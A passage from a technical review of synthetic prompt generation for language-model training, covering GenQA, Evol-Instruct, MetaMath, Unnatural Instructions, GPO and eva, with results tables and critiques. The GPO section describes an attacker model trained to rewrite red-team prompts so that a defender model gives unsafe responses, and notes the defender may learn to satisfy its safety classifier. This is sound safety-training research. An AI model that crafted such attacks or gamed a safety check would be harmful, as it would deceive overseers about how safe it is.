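In their simplest demonstration, they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro for a random color 1,000 times, and it named only 33 different colors. When they instead asked it to list 100 colors and then state the one at a randomly chosen position, 1,000 runs produced 383 different colors. Adding a second list, of variants of the chosen color, raised the count to 782.

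One version of the prompt for questions had the model list 60 topics, pick one, list 60 subtopics, pick one of those, and write a question that only an expert in the subtopic could answer. Other versions started from a topic list that Gemini had written earlier. The finished collection has about 11 million questions.

The team measured diversity by finding each question's nearest neighbor, the most similar other question according to an embedding model. They compared 3,000 questions from each type of prompt, and the two types that used lists in these ways produced the least similar neighbors. GenQA as a whole did about as well as two smaller synthetic collections. This test is good at finding near-duplicates, but it can't detect a missing subject.

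The researchers' choice of which broad kinds of question to include in GenQA had a large effect on its mix of topics. About 60% of the collection is academic questions, including a set on the topics of a popular benchmark, while about 3% is questions about popular culture and daily life. Training on more of the data improved results only slightly. A model trained on all of GenQA scored 6.91 on MT-bench, a test of conversation, while one trained on less than a tenth of it scored 6.82.

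### How alike model-written text is

More recent research has measured how similar models' answers are, as well as their prompts. For *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 models each answered 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, 50 times per request. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Writing prompts is also an open-ended task, so adding a second company's model may not fill many of the gaps left by the first.

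Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue that these figures exaggerate the problem (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). They examined pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how they separated the ideas. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But the original study didn't measure how much people's answers would resemble each other.

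*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) does include a human comparison, using school mathematics problems, which are similar to prompts. Six models, including GPT-5.2, wrote problems for 20 units of a curriculum that already had 1,477 human-written problems. Within each unit, the models' problems repeated one another's wording more than the human problems did, with Self-BLEU scores 73% to 136% higher. Embedding similarity was 41% to 112% higher. The models also concentrated on the kinds of task that were already most common in the human material. Part of the gap probably arose because the human problems belonged to separate lessons, while the models worked from a summary of the whole unit. Even so, this is the best evidence here that models write a narrower range of prompts than people do.

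Model-written prompts can also differ from real ones in style. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) compared 78,000 synthetic instructions in Russian with 2,100 that experts wrote. The synthetic ones were more repetitive and read like exam questions, while the experts' were more conversational and closer to what users write.

By contrast, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives Magpie a diversity score of 0.92, almost the same as WildChat's 0.93. But this score is based on the average similarity between pairs of prompts, a kind of measure that Su and colleagues found weaker than several alternatives.

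### Personas, topic lists and real questions

A popular remedy is to have the model write as an invented person, such as a nurse or a retired engineer. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of such prompts with two written by people. The compression ratio in the table shows how much a program can shrink the text, and repetitive text shrinks more.

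| Prompts | Written by | Compression ratio (lower is more varied) | Self-repetition (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 2.58 | 2.95 |
| No Robots | People | 2.47 | 4.10 |
| PersonaHub | Models with personas | 2.84 | 5.73 |
| Tülu 3 | Models with personas | 3.20 | 6.96 |

The persona-based prompts were less varied on these measures and the study's other three. The comparison included no model-written prompts without personas, so it can't show whether personas increased variety. A separate experiment on answers suggests that they help a little. Personas lowered the compression ratio of DeepSeek-V3's answers from 2.36 to 2.27. With each description cut to a few words, such as "a PR manager", the ratio was 2.30.

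In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), models wrote search queries for online shopping. Giving them a persona, a list of attributes or both hardly changed a standard measure of word variety, but instructions on how to phrase the query changed it much more.

More varied wording doesn't necessarily bring more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of embedding spread rose from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. Tan and colleagues tried two other ways of prompting for diversity. They had the model write 20 mathematics problems at once and either estimate how likely each problem was or make the set reflect diverse teaching values. Both methods mostly changed the wording and left the range of tasks as narrow as before.

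When someone knows which subject is missing, naming it works better. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) extended Self-Instruct by giving the model a topic and a type of instruction for each new task. Xu and colleagues noticed that Magpie had produced few reasoning problems and that their models were weak at reasoning. They told the generating models to expect questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and added 150,000 of the resulting examples to the training set. The score on a test of school mathematics rose from 47.9% to 63.1%. But if a model writes the list of topics, as Gemini did for GenQA, the list may have gaps too.

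Another remedy is to start from text that people have written. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) had a model rewrite real text to remove toxic content. The result was slightly more varied than the original and much more varied than a set of synthetic conversations. *FineInstructions* (2026) turned questions from real users into 4.3 million templates, then filled them in with material from web documents to make about a billion instructions. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the total, so the collection doesn't depend on a few seeds as Self-Instruct does. But about half of the instructions come from GooAQ, a set of questions based on Google's search suggestions, and 27% come from Reddit. Only about 15% come from two collections of chatbot conversations, so most of the instructions follow questions that people asked a search engine or each other.

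## WizardLM and MetaMath: making prompts harder and rephrasing them

Self-Instruct adds new tasks to a collection but has no step that makes tasks harder. *WizardLM* (2023) took 52,000 prompts that Stanford researchers had made with Self-Instruct for their Alpaca model and used ChatGPT to rewrite them over several rounds into more demanding versions. The paper's premise is that people write few difficult prompts, because few annotators are experts and inventing hard tasks is tiring.

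### How Evol-Instruct rewrites a prompt

WizardLM's method, Evol-Instruct, has six operations and picks one at random for each prompt in each round. Five of them deepen the prompt:

- add a constraint or requirement
- ask about the subject in more depth or breadth
- replace general concepts with specific ones
- ask explicitly for several steps of reasoning
- add material to work on, such as a table, a database or some code

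The sixth operation broadens the collection by having ChatGPT write a new prompt in the same domain as the old one, about as long and difficult, but on a rarer topic.

The deepening instructions call for a prompt that is "a bit harder" for AI systems but that people can still understand and answer. Most of them let ChatGPT add only 10 to 20 words at a time because, according to *WizardLM*, a collection full of extremely complex prompts would make the trained model generalize worse.

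Here is how a made-up prompt, "Suggest a dinner for tonight", might change over three rounds:

| Round | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add a constraint | "Suggest a dinner for tonight for four people, one of whom cannot eat anything containing milk." |
| 2 | Ask for reasoning | The same, plus "Compare the cost of two options step by step before you choose the cheaper one." |
| 3 | Add material | The same, plus a table of what is in the kitchen and what the nearest shop charges |

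If the first round had used the broadening operation, it might have produced "Plan three days of meals for a small sailing boat with no refrigerator." Each round has a one-in-six chance of using broadening, so about $(5/6)^4\approx48\%$ of the original prompts would go through WizardLM's four rounds without it.

ChatGPT then answers each new prompt, and the program discards the prompt in any of four cases:

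1. ChatGPT judges that it asks for the same thing as the old prompt.
2. The response contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which often means that ChatGPT couldn't cope.
3. The response consists only of punctuation and very common words.
4. The prompt has copied a phrase such as "rewritten prompt" from ChatGPT's instructions.

When a rewrite fails, the previous version goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. Four rounds without failures would have produced 260,000 prompts, counting the originals. The final set had about 250,000, so the rules seem to have rejected only about one rewrite in twenty.

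None of the rules checks whether the response is correct. The second rule also has a drawback for alignment because it would discard a harmful request that ChatGPT had properly refused in one sentence.

### WizardLM's results in 2023

The researchers created WizardLM by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 70,000 of the prompts, paired with ChatGPT's responses. They compared it with Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. Ten annotators ranked responses to 218 test prompts, which the team had collected from forums and other sources to spread difficulty more evenly than earlier tests did. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's. On Vicuna's own 80 test prompts, the lead was 3.8 points.

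ChatGPT still beat WizardLM overall, by 40.8% to 28.0%. On the hardest prompts, however, the annotators preferred WizardLM by 42.9% to 35.0%, while GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT. *WizardLM* attributes this disagreement partly to people's preference for tidy formatting, an explanation that weakens the claim that the model was better at hard tasks.

The comparison with Vicuna also doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the two training sets had different subjects and responses, and ShareGPT's entries were whole conversations. Two later studies looked at difficulty more directly.

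### Whether harder prompts train better models

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared ways of measuring a prompt's complexity. With each measure, they picked the 6,000 most complex examples from each of two pools, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them, and scored the result on MT-bench. One pool held 300,000 examples from the best open collections of the time, including WizardLM's, and the other held 100,000 lower-quality examples.

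Evol Complexity, a measure of prompt complexity, builds on Evol-Instruct. The researchers rewrote each of 2,000 prompts five times. ChatGPT tended to give most prompts similar scores when it rated them one at a time, so the researchers showed it the original and its five rewrites together and asked it to rank and score them against one another. They then trained a small model to predict the scores.

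| Rule for choosing 6,000 examples | Better pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Evol Complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Number of topic and intention tags | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Length of the prompt | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Random choice | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Evol Complexity, from only 50,000 examples | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| ChatGPT's direct rating, from only 50,000 examples | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the response is to the untrained model) | 4.06 | 1.89 |

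Evol Complexity did best in both pools, but several other plausible measures did no better than picking at random, and some did much worse. Long prompts weren't reliably useful. Choosing by perplexity mostly selected examples with very short responses, so its low scores are weak evidence about difficulty.

The evidence for even the winning measure seems weaker on closer inspection. When it chose from only 50,000 examples of the better pool, it scored slightly below random choice. It also adds up the scores of every turn in a conversation, so a long chat of easy requests can outrank a single hard one. Some of its advantage may therefore come from selecting long conversations, which would help on a multi-turn test like MT-bench.

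In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) produced harder prompts by having GPT-4o write them in the role of various experts, such as doctors and engineers. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of these prompts at 7.39 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.65 for Magpie's. It also answered each prompt several times, and a reward model picked the best answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, fine-tuned on 30,000 of these examples, won 32.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length. The same model trained on 300,000 Magpie examples won 24.1%.

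To test whether difficulty caused the improvement, the team had a model rewrite 10,000 PiKa prompts into much easier ones on the same topics, then rewrite those again. The model also wrote new responses each time. The table includes two more sets of 10,000 that the team made for other comparisons.

| Prompts | Difficulty | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prompts | 7.39 | 31.0% | 30.3% |
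| Rewritten once to be easier | 3.64 | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| Rewritten twice | 2.91 | 21.9% | 15.0% |
| Written without expert roles | 3.11 | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Expert prompts, responses from Llama 3 70B | 7.39 | 14.6% | 16.3% |

The first three rows fit the idea that harder prompts help. But a harder prompt calls for a fuller response, and in supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate the response. The raw win rate halved while the corrected one fell by about 30%, which suggests the models trained on easier prompts also learned to write shorter answers.

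The last two rows are harder to explain mainly by difficulty. The prompts written without expert roles were slightly harder than the twice-simplified ones, yet the model trained on them did far worse. The prompts written without roles were also highly repetitive, with an average distance of 0.02 between each prompt and its nearest neighbor, compared with 0.50 for the expert prompts. When a weaker model wrote the responses to prompts of the same difficulty, more than half the benefit disappeared, and easy prompts with good responses worked better than hard prompts with mediocre ones. Similarly, the dilemmas in Anthropic's advice dataset did little good without carefully rewritten responses.

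PiKa's lead was also limited to tests in which a model judges open-ended responses. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on PiKa averaged 63.5, compared with 63.2 for Magpie and 64.0 for WildChat.

Supervised fine-tuning can't fully separate the two effects, because a much harder prompt needs a different response. Reinforcement learning would allow a cleaner test, since the model writes its own responses.

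Prompts can be made too complex. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) ran Evol-Instruct for three rounds with the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The smaller model's rewrites were better training data for following precise instructions, and some evolved prompts were so complicated and hard to understand that they lowered performance.

### Prompts that look hard and prompts the model gets wrong

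All these difficulty ratings came from a judge that read the prompt. A prompt that looks hard to such a judge can still be easy for the model being trained. For example, one PiKa prompt asks for the common causes of eye twitching, then relaxation techniques, dietary adjustments, medical treatments, and the rare cases that call for surgery. The prompt has many parts, but most of the answers can be found in a health leaflet.

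A school problem in *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) looks much simpler. (This is a different Yu from the one who reviewed safety benchmarks.) Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. Allen is now $162\times 11/18=99$, so the answer is 109. Three fine-tuned models of the time got it wrong. One of them, WizardMath, had been trained with a mathematical version of Evol-Instruct and answered 76.

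The difference matters most in reinforcement learning, where a prompt that the model always handles well gives it little to learn from. Running the model on a prompt, as the Olmo team did, shows whether this is the case. That is straightforward when a program can check the answer, but for a request like the dinner prompt, someone first has to decide what counts as failure.

WizardLM and PiKa chose prompts without testing the model they were about to train. Liu and colleagues tried measures that involved the model, such as perplexity, but perplexity measures how unlikely the model is to produce a response from another source, not whether its own response would be bad. A later method, eva, still rewrites prompts with Evol-Instruct, but first looks for prompts on which the model in training can improve.

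### MetaMath: rephrasing questions and turning them around

Yu and colleagues started from two sets of about 7,500 training problems each. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder ones from high-school competitions. They used GPT-3.5 to enlarge both sets, and their main example shows how:

- **Original question:** James buys 5 packs of beef that weigh 4 pounds each, at $5.50 a pound. How much did he pay? (The answer is $110.)
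- **Rephrased:** What was James's total bill for 5 four-pound packs of beef priced at $5.50 per pound?
- **Turned around:** James buys $x$ packs of beef that weigh 4 pounds each, at $5.50 a pound, and pays $110. What is $x$?

The last version has the model work backward. The beef costs $4x\times5.5=22x$ dollars, so $22x=110$ and $x=5$. Yu and colleagues used two forms of this, one that rewrites the original question and its answer as a statement and one that keeps the original question and adds the answer at the end. They also had GPT-3.5 write more solutions to the original questions.

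A program kept only solutions that reached the known answer. This removed rephrasings that changed the problem, but also valid ones that GPT-3.5 could not solve. GPT-3.5 solved 76.3% of the rephrased questions and 80.7% of the originals, so rephrasing probably changed few of the problems.

The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different combinations. These are its scores after training on data made from GSM8K:

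| Training data | Score on GSM8K | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions and solutions | 41.6% | 3.0% |
| Original questions, many more solutions | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Rephrased questions, new solutions | 59.7% | 4.4% |
| Both | 60.6% | 4.4% |
| Both, plus questions turned around | 64.4% | 5.7% |

Training on rephrased questions raises the GSM8K score by 18 points, and training on new solutions to the original questions raises it by the same amount, to within a tenth of a point. Adding rephrased questions to the new solutions raises the score by only one more point. Almost all of the apparent benefit of rephrasing must therefore come from the extra solutions that accompany the rephrased questions.

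The combined sets were also larger, so a fairer comparison adds the same amount of each kind of data. Yu and colleagues started with 80,000 extra solutions and added 20,000 examples of one type at a time. More solutions raised accuracy by 0.1 points, rephrased questions raised it by 0.4, and the two kinds of turned-around question raised it by 2.3 and 2.6. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a gain of 0.4 points is about five questions and could easily be chance, while the two larger gains are each 30 questions or more.

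Yu and colleagues explain this by how different the new examples are from the old ones. For $M$ new examples, they calculate

$$d_{\text{gain}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \min_{j}\ \big\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is an embedding, $x_i$ is a new example and $x_j$ ranges over the existing ones. In words, it is the average squared distance from each new example to its closest match in the collection. Adding solutions to old questions gave a value of only 0.05. Rephrasing gave more and turning questions around gave more still, in line with the improvements in accuracy.

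Adding backward questions worked because the training set lacked them. MetaMath built a test of 1,270 backward questions, and existing models did much worse on it than on ordinary questions. The researchers knew about this gap beforehand, had a rule for filling it, and could check the answers, which is true of few gaps in alignment data.

Training on all the rewrites of school problems raised the score on competition problems only from 3.0% to 5.7%, as the MATH column shows. Training on rewrites of the competition problems themselves raised it to 17.7%.

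### Unnatural Instructions: when paraphrase does help

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) more than tripled the size of their *Unnatural Instructions* dataset by paraphrasing. Starting from 15 examples, they had a version of GPT-3 write 68,478 new ones, much as Self-Instruct did. The 15 examples all came from one research dataset with a stiff, official style ("Your task is to summarize the article in a sentence"). The model then wrote alternative wordings for each instruction, often shorter and less formal, and the researchers paired these with the original inputs and outputs, bringing the total to 240,670 examples.

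They trained an 11-billion-parameter model with and without the paraphrases:

| Test | Without paraphrases | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions (the source of the seeds) | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| T0's unseen tasks | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| BIG-bench Hard, original format | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| BIG-bench Hard, rewritten as questions | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| LMentry (basic language skills) | 42.0 | 50.7 |

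The two BIG-bench rows are the most informative because they contain the same 23 tasks in different formats. Without paraphrases, the model scored almost twice as well in one format as in the other, but with them it scored about the same in both. The paraphrases kept the format from lowering the model's score but didn't teach it the tasks.

Honovich and colleagues found that paraphrasing still improved results on LMentry when they held the number of examples constant, so the gain didn't come only from having more examples. The small loss on Super-Natural Instructions also makes sense, because models score better on that test when they have learned one consistent style.

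Paraphrasing doesn't fix errors in the original examples. The researchers checked 200 examples before paraphrasing and found that 56.5% were fully correct. Because the process reused the original inputs and outputs, it would have copied many of the errors.

### What rewriting leaves unchanged

Paraphrasing a prompt adds new wordings of the same situation. "What should I cook this evening?" is another way to ask for a dinner suggestion, and a model should answer both versions alike. Making a prompt harder adds constraints to the situation, such as a guest who can't have milk. Turning a question around goes further by producing a new problem, but it requires a question with a definite answer, and the new problem stays within the same subject.

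After any of these changes, the prompt is still a user asking a chatbot about dinner. The changes don't give the assistant a shopping account to spend money from, place a stranger's instructions in a recipe page, or have the user mention ten messages earlier that they have stopped eating. A collection could hold a million such rewrites without including any of these situations.

This limit comes more from the usual list of operations than from rewriting itself. Anthropic did something similar to Evol-Instruct when it added tools and longer system prompts to its safety environments, which changed the situation but left the users' messages alone. A developer could add "give the assistant a tool" or "add an earlier conversation" to the list, but would first have to think of these operations.

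### How much wording matters to current models

Paraphrasing adds no new situations, but it would still help a lot if models reacted strongly to wording. The largest reported effects of wording often concern the format of the answer. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* reports that early Nemotron models' accuracy on science questions varied by up to 15 points depending on the phrasing. The models could often solve the problem but put the answer in the wrong format, so the scoring program missed it. NVIDIA now combines training questions with over 1,000 machine-written phrasings, using a standard phrasing 25% of the time and a varied one 75%. NVIDIA says this improved robustness but gives no before-and-after scores.

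*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about published tests. Most of the sensitivity to prompts disappeared when a language model, rather than a program looking for an exact pattern, judged the answers.

Some of it is real, however. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several wordings of the same factual and mathematical questions, with no randomness in how the models answered. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but individual answers changed far more. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of one set of factual questions right in the original wording, the best score of any model on that set, and 37.4% averaged over all wordings. Yet for 13.9% of the questions, its result on the original wording (right, wrong or no answer) differed from its most common result, with gains on some questions cancelling out losses on others.

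Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent. In the Qwen 3 family, such mismatches on GSM8K fell from 17.7% of questions for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. Faulty paraphrases may explain a small share of the remaining mismatches, because human checkers agreed that only 92% to 98% of the question pairs had the same meaning, but a stricter check did not change the conclusions.

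Newer models still have some of this problem. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling the premises of a logic problem hardly affected GPT-5, but fully rewriting them as well lowered its score by another 11 points. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that paraphrasing had no measurable effect on the accuracy of four models that read pathology slides, although it changed 8% to 23% of their answers.

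Those tests measure ability. Alignment training is more concerned with behavior, and the few available results suggest that a prompt's wording affects behavior less than its content does. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts that asked models to make a decision and found no reliable shift in four models' choices. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), every phrasing of an instruction to consider multiple approaches made the models reason more, but the increase ranged from 3 to 6.7 times. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured sycophancy under different test conditions, each worded several ways, and found that the conditions produced about twice as much variation as the wordings.

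Paraphrase is probably worth a modest share of a developer's effort. It should help most when the existing prompts all follow one template, as they did in *Unnatural Instructions*. It may also matter for refusals, because someone with a harmful request can try many wordings and needs only one that works. Zheng and colleagues include paraphrase as a baseline in their safety training, which is a fair test of whether a more sophisticated method is worth the extra effort.

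Paraphrases written by a model also tend to lack the mistakes that people often make in their messages. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in its reasoning mode by 14.7 points on average. A developer who wants prompts with such errors would have to ask the model to include them.

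## GPO and eva: generating prompts where the model does badly

Self-Instruct, Evol-Instruct and paraphrasing produce new prompts without checking how well the model being trained would answer them. Two methods from 2024 use the model's own performance to decide which prompts to write. Zheng and colleagues introduced Game-theoretical Preference Optimization (GPO). *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduced eva, short for Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play. Both rely on a reward model's scores, but they do opposite things with a prompt when all the model's answers to it are bad.

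### GPO: an attacker and a defender

Zheng and colleagues want prompts to adapt to the model's weaknesses. They also warn that a model trained on a fixed collection of prompts may stop improving because the reward model can no longer distinguish between its responses.

GPO therefore trains a second language model, the attacker, to write prompts that the first model, the defender, handles badly. The objective is

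$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-R_{\text{div}}(x)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the defender, $\mu$ is the attacker's distribution over prompts, and $r$ is the reward model's score. $R_{\text{div}}$ is a diversity reward that is higher for prompts unlike the attacker's earlier ones. The main change from ordinary RLHF is that $\mu$ replaces the fixed collection $D$. The defender is trained to maximize the whole expression, and the attacker is trained to minimize it by producing prompts that lead to low scores or differ from its earlier ones.

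The defender trains for 200 steps on the attacker's prompts, then the attacker trains for 400 steps against the defender, and the cycle repeats. A KL penalty keeps each model close to its version from the previous round. GPO's defender can therefore drift further over many rounds than a model trained with ordinary RLHF, where the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point throughout.

The diversity reward combines word overlap (Self-BLEU) with embedding similarity. Without such a reward, the attacker does best by repeating the lowest-scoring prompt. In the paper's examples, an attacker trained without the diversity reward turned two unrelated requests into almost the same question.

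In practice the attacker rewrites existing prompts, although the formula allows it to write any prompt. Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro rewrite prompts from Anthropic's red-team data, then fine-tuned the attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, on 20,000 of the rewrites. During reinforcement learning, they gave the attacker 40,000 harmful prompts to rewrite. Nothing in this process would lead the attacker to add tools or a long conversation.

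### Attack success rates

The researchers tested the defender on 2,000 of Anthropic's red-team prompts, 700 prompts from BeaverTails, and 360 from ToxicChat, which collects messages from users of an online chatbot. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled unsafe.

| Training | Anthropic | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 30.18% | 34.22% | 37.50% |
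| Paraphrased prompts | 31.65% | 33.91% | 35.94% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 10.89% | 8.28% | 24.06% |
| GPO without the diversity reward | 9.27% | 7.81% | 21.88% |
| GPO with the diversity reward | 4.54% | 3.44% | 14.37% |

Compared with RLHF, the full method more than halved the rate on two of the three datasets. It also lowered the rate from 16.67% to 10.42% on less common types of attempts to get around safety training, which the researchers had kept out of the attacker's initial training.

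Adding the diversity reward accounted for roughly 75% to 90% of the total improvement over RLHF, depending on the dataset. Searching for weak spots without it improved on RLHF by only 1.6 points on Anthropic's prompts and by about three responses out of 700 on BeaverTails.

It is therefore unclear how much the defender gained from prompts that adapted to it and how much from varied prompts of any kind. The results don't include a defender trained on equally varied prompts from an attacker that never adapted, which would help separate the two. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) comes closer, reporting that training the attacker and defender together improved safety by a further 17.33% over training the defender against a static attacker. Attackers trained alone settled into producing similar prompts, while those facing a changing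 defender produced more varied ones, so adaptation may help partly by increasing variety.

The paraphrase row is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper describes this baseline only briefly, and its scores are so close to those of supervised fine-tuning that the model may not have been trained with reinforcement learning. If so, the comparison with GPO would reflect the effect of reinforcement learning as well as the choice of prompts.

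Testing with Llama Guard is another limitation, because Zheng and colleagues also name it as a usual source of the safety reward in training. The defender may partly have learned to satisfy the classifier. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score on these three tests.

Searching for a model's weak spots can also narrow the range of prompts. On the paper's diversity measure, Anthropic's original prompts scored 0.91, while the attacker's rewrites scored 0.70 with the diversity reward and 0.52 without it.

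### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Zheng and colleagues prove that their game converges to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Writing $J(\pi,\mu)$ for the objective above, they measure the distance from equilibrium as

$$\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\mu)-\min_{\mu'}J(\pi,\mu').$$

This is the total the two players could gain if each switched to the best reply to the other's strategy. By the theorem, this total is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the bound.

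The guarantee applies to the average of all the defenders and all the attackers, not to the last pair. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if both players always choose the move that beats the opponent's last one, they can cycle through the moves forever, and anyone who knows a player's next move can beat it. Yet over time each plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and nobody can exploit that mixture. To use the averaged defender, a developer would have to keep every past version and pick one at random for each response, but in practice GPO keeps the last one.

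The proof also assumes that each player finds the exact optimum in every round, starting from a uniform distribution over all possible texts. That is a very large space. If rewards are at most 1 in size, the attacker's part of the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal{X}|}{T}},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible prompts. For prompts of 50 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, $\log|\mathcal{X}|$ is about 519, and the bound falls below 0.1 only after more than 100,000 rounds. Real training could converge much faster than this, but the theorem doesn't promise that it will.

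Even an exact equilibrium would guarantee only that the defender has the best possible worst-case score from the reward model, which is valuable if the scores match people's judgments. If the reward model gives a harmful response a high score, the attacker isn't rewarded for writing prompts that produce it.

### eva: estimate, sample and evolve

Ye and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, wanted to improve helpfulness in general rather than resistance to attacks. Instead of training an attacker, eva adds three steps before a round of training:

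1. **Estimate:** the model writes six responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The prompt's own score is the best reward minus the worst.
2. **Sample:** a program draws a quarter of the prompts, with chances proportional to their scores.
3. **Evolve:** a language model rewrites the drawn prompts using Evol-Instruct. Rewrites make up 80% of the new collection and originals the other 20%.

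The model then answers the new prompts and trains on the best and worst response to each. The main experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. A wide gap between the two responses gives the model a clear preference to learn.

The researchers first trained Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection they describe as mainly human-written. For the second round, they used either eva's prompts or 10,000 new UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, where one GPT-4 model compares the trained model's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. SPPO, SimPO and ORPO are other ways of training on preferences.

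| Training method | After round one | Round two, eva's prompts | Round two, new human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 60.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |

With DPO, the two kinds of prompt did about equally well, since the 0.3-point difference amounts to fewer than two of the 500 test prompts. With SimPO, eva's 6.1-point lead is harder to dismiss. Another version of eva updated the prompts continuously during reinforcement learning. Starting from 10,000 human prompts and training on 30,000 in all, it reached 62.4%. This is a good result for a developer who has run out of prompts, since training on 60,000 human prompts reached 62.7%.

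Eva's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, DPO scored 55.0% after the first round, then 55.4% with eva's prompts and 55.7% with new human ones. After three rounds of DPO, eva led by one point on Arena-Hard. With 20,000 prompts per round, training on human prompts lowered the model's score from 53.2% to 46.8%, while eva reached 61.4%. More data of the same kind shouldn't normally do that much damage, so the comparison may depend heavily on the training settings.

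The new human prompts also came from the collection that the model had already trained on. The experiment shows that eva can replace more prompts from that collection, but not that it can replace prompts written to fill a known gap.

### How much the choice of prompts matters

Ye and colleagues reran the second round of DPO with parts of the method removed or changed.

| Prompts in round two | Arena-Hard |
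|---|---|
| None (round one only) | 51.6% |
| Chosen by eva's score, not rewritten | 55.3% |
| Chosen uniformly, then rewritten | 57.5% |
| Chosen by eva's score, then rewritten | 60.1% |
| Favoring high average reward, then rewritten | 58.5% |
| Favoring low average reward, then rewritten | 56.7% |
| Favoring high variance in reward, then rewritten | 54.8% |
| Favoring a small gap between best and worst, then rewritten | 52.3% |

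Rewriting prompts without regard to their scores accounts for 5.9 of the 8.5 points that eva gained. Choosing which prompts to rewrite by score adds the other 2.6 points, a difference of 13 of the 500 test prompts that could be due to chance. Choosing badly had a clearer effect, since favoring prompts with a small gap between their best and worst responses removed nearly all the benefit.

The result for variance is puzzling because variance and the best-minus-worst gap both measure how spread out the rewards are, yet they led to scores more than five points apart. Ye and colleagues found that the two were only weakly correlated and that variances clustered at low values. Differences of a few points in this table may also be mostly noise.

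### A prompt on which every answer is bad

Suppose a collection has three prompts, and the model writes three responses to each.

| Responses | Rewards | Average | Best minus worst | Chance that eva draws it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 87.5% |
| All bad | 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 6.25% |
| All good | 0.9, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 6.25% |

On a single draw, eva is equally unlikely to pick a prompt the model always gets wrong or one it always gets right. Leaving aside the diversity reward, GPO's attacker would favor the prompt with the lowest average score, where every answer is bad.

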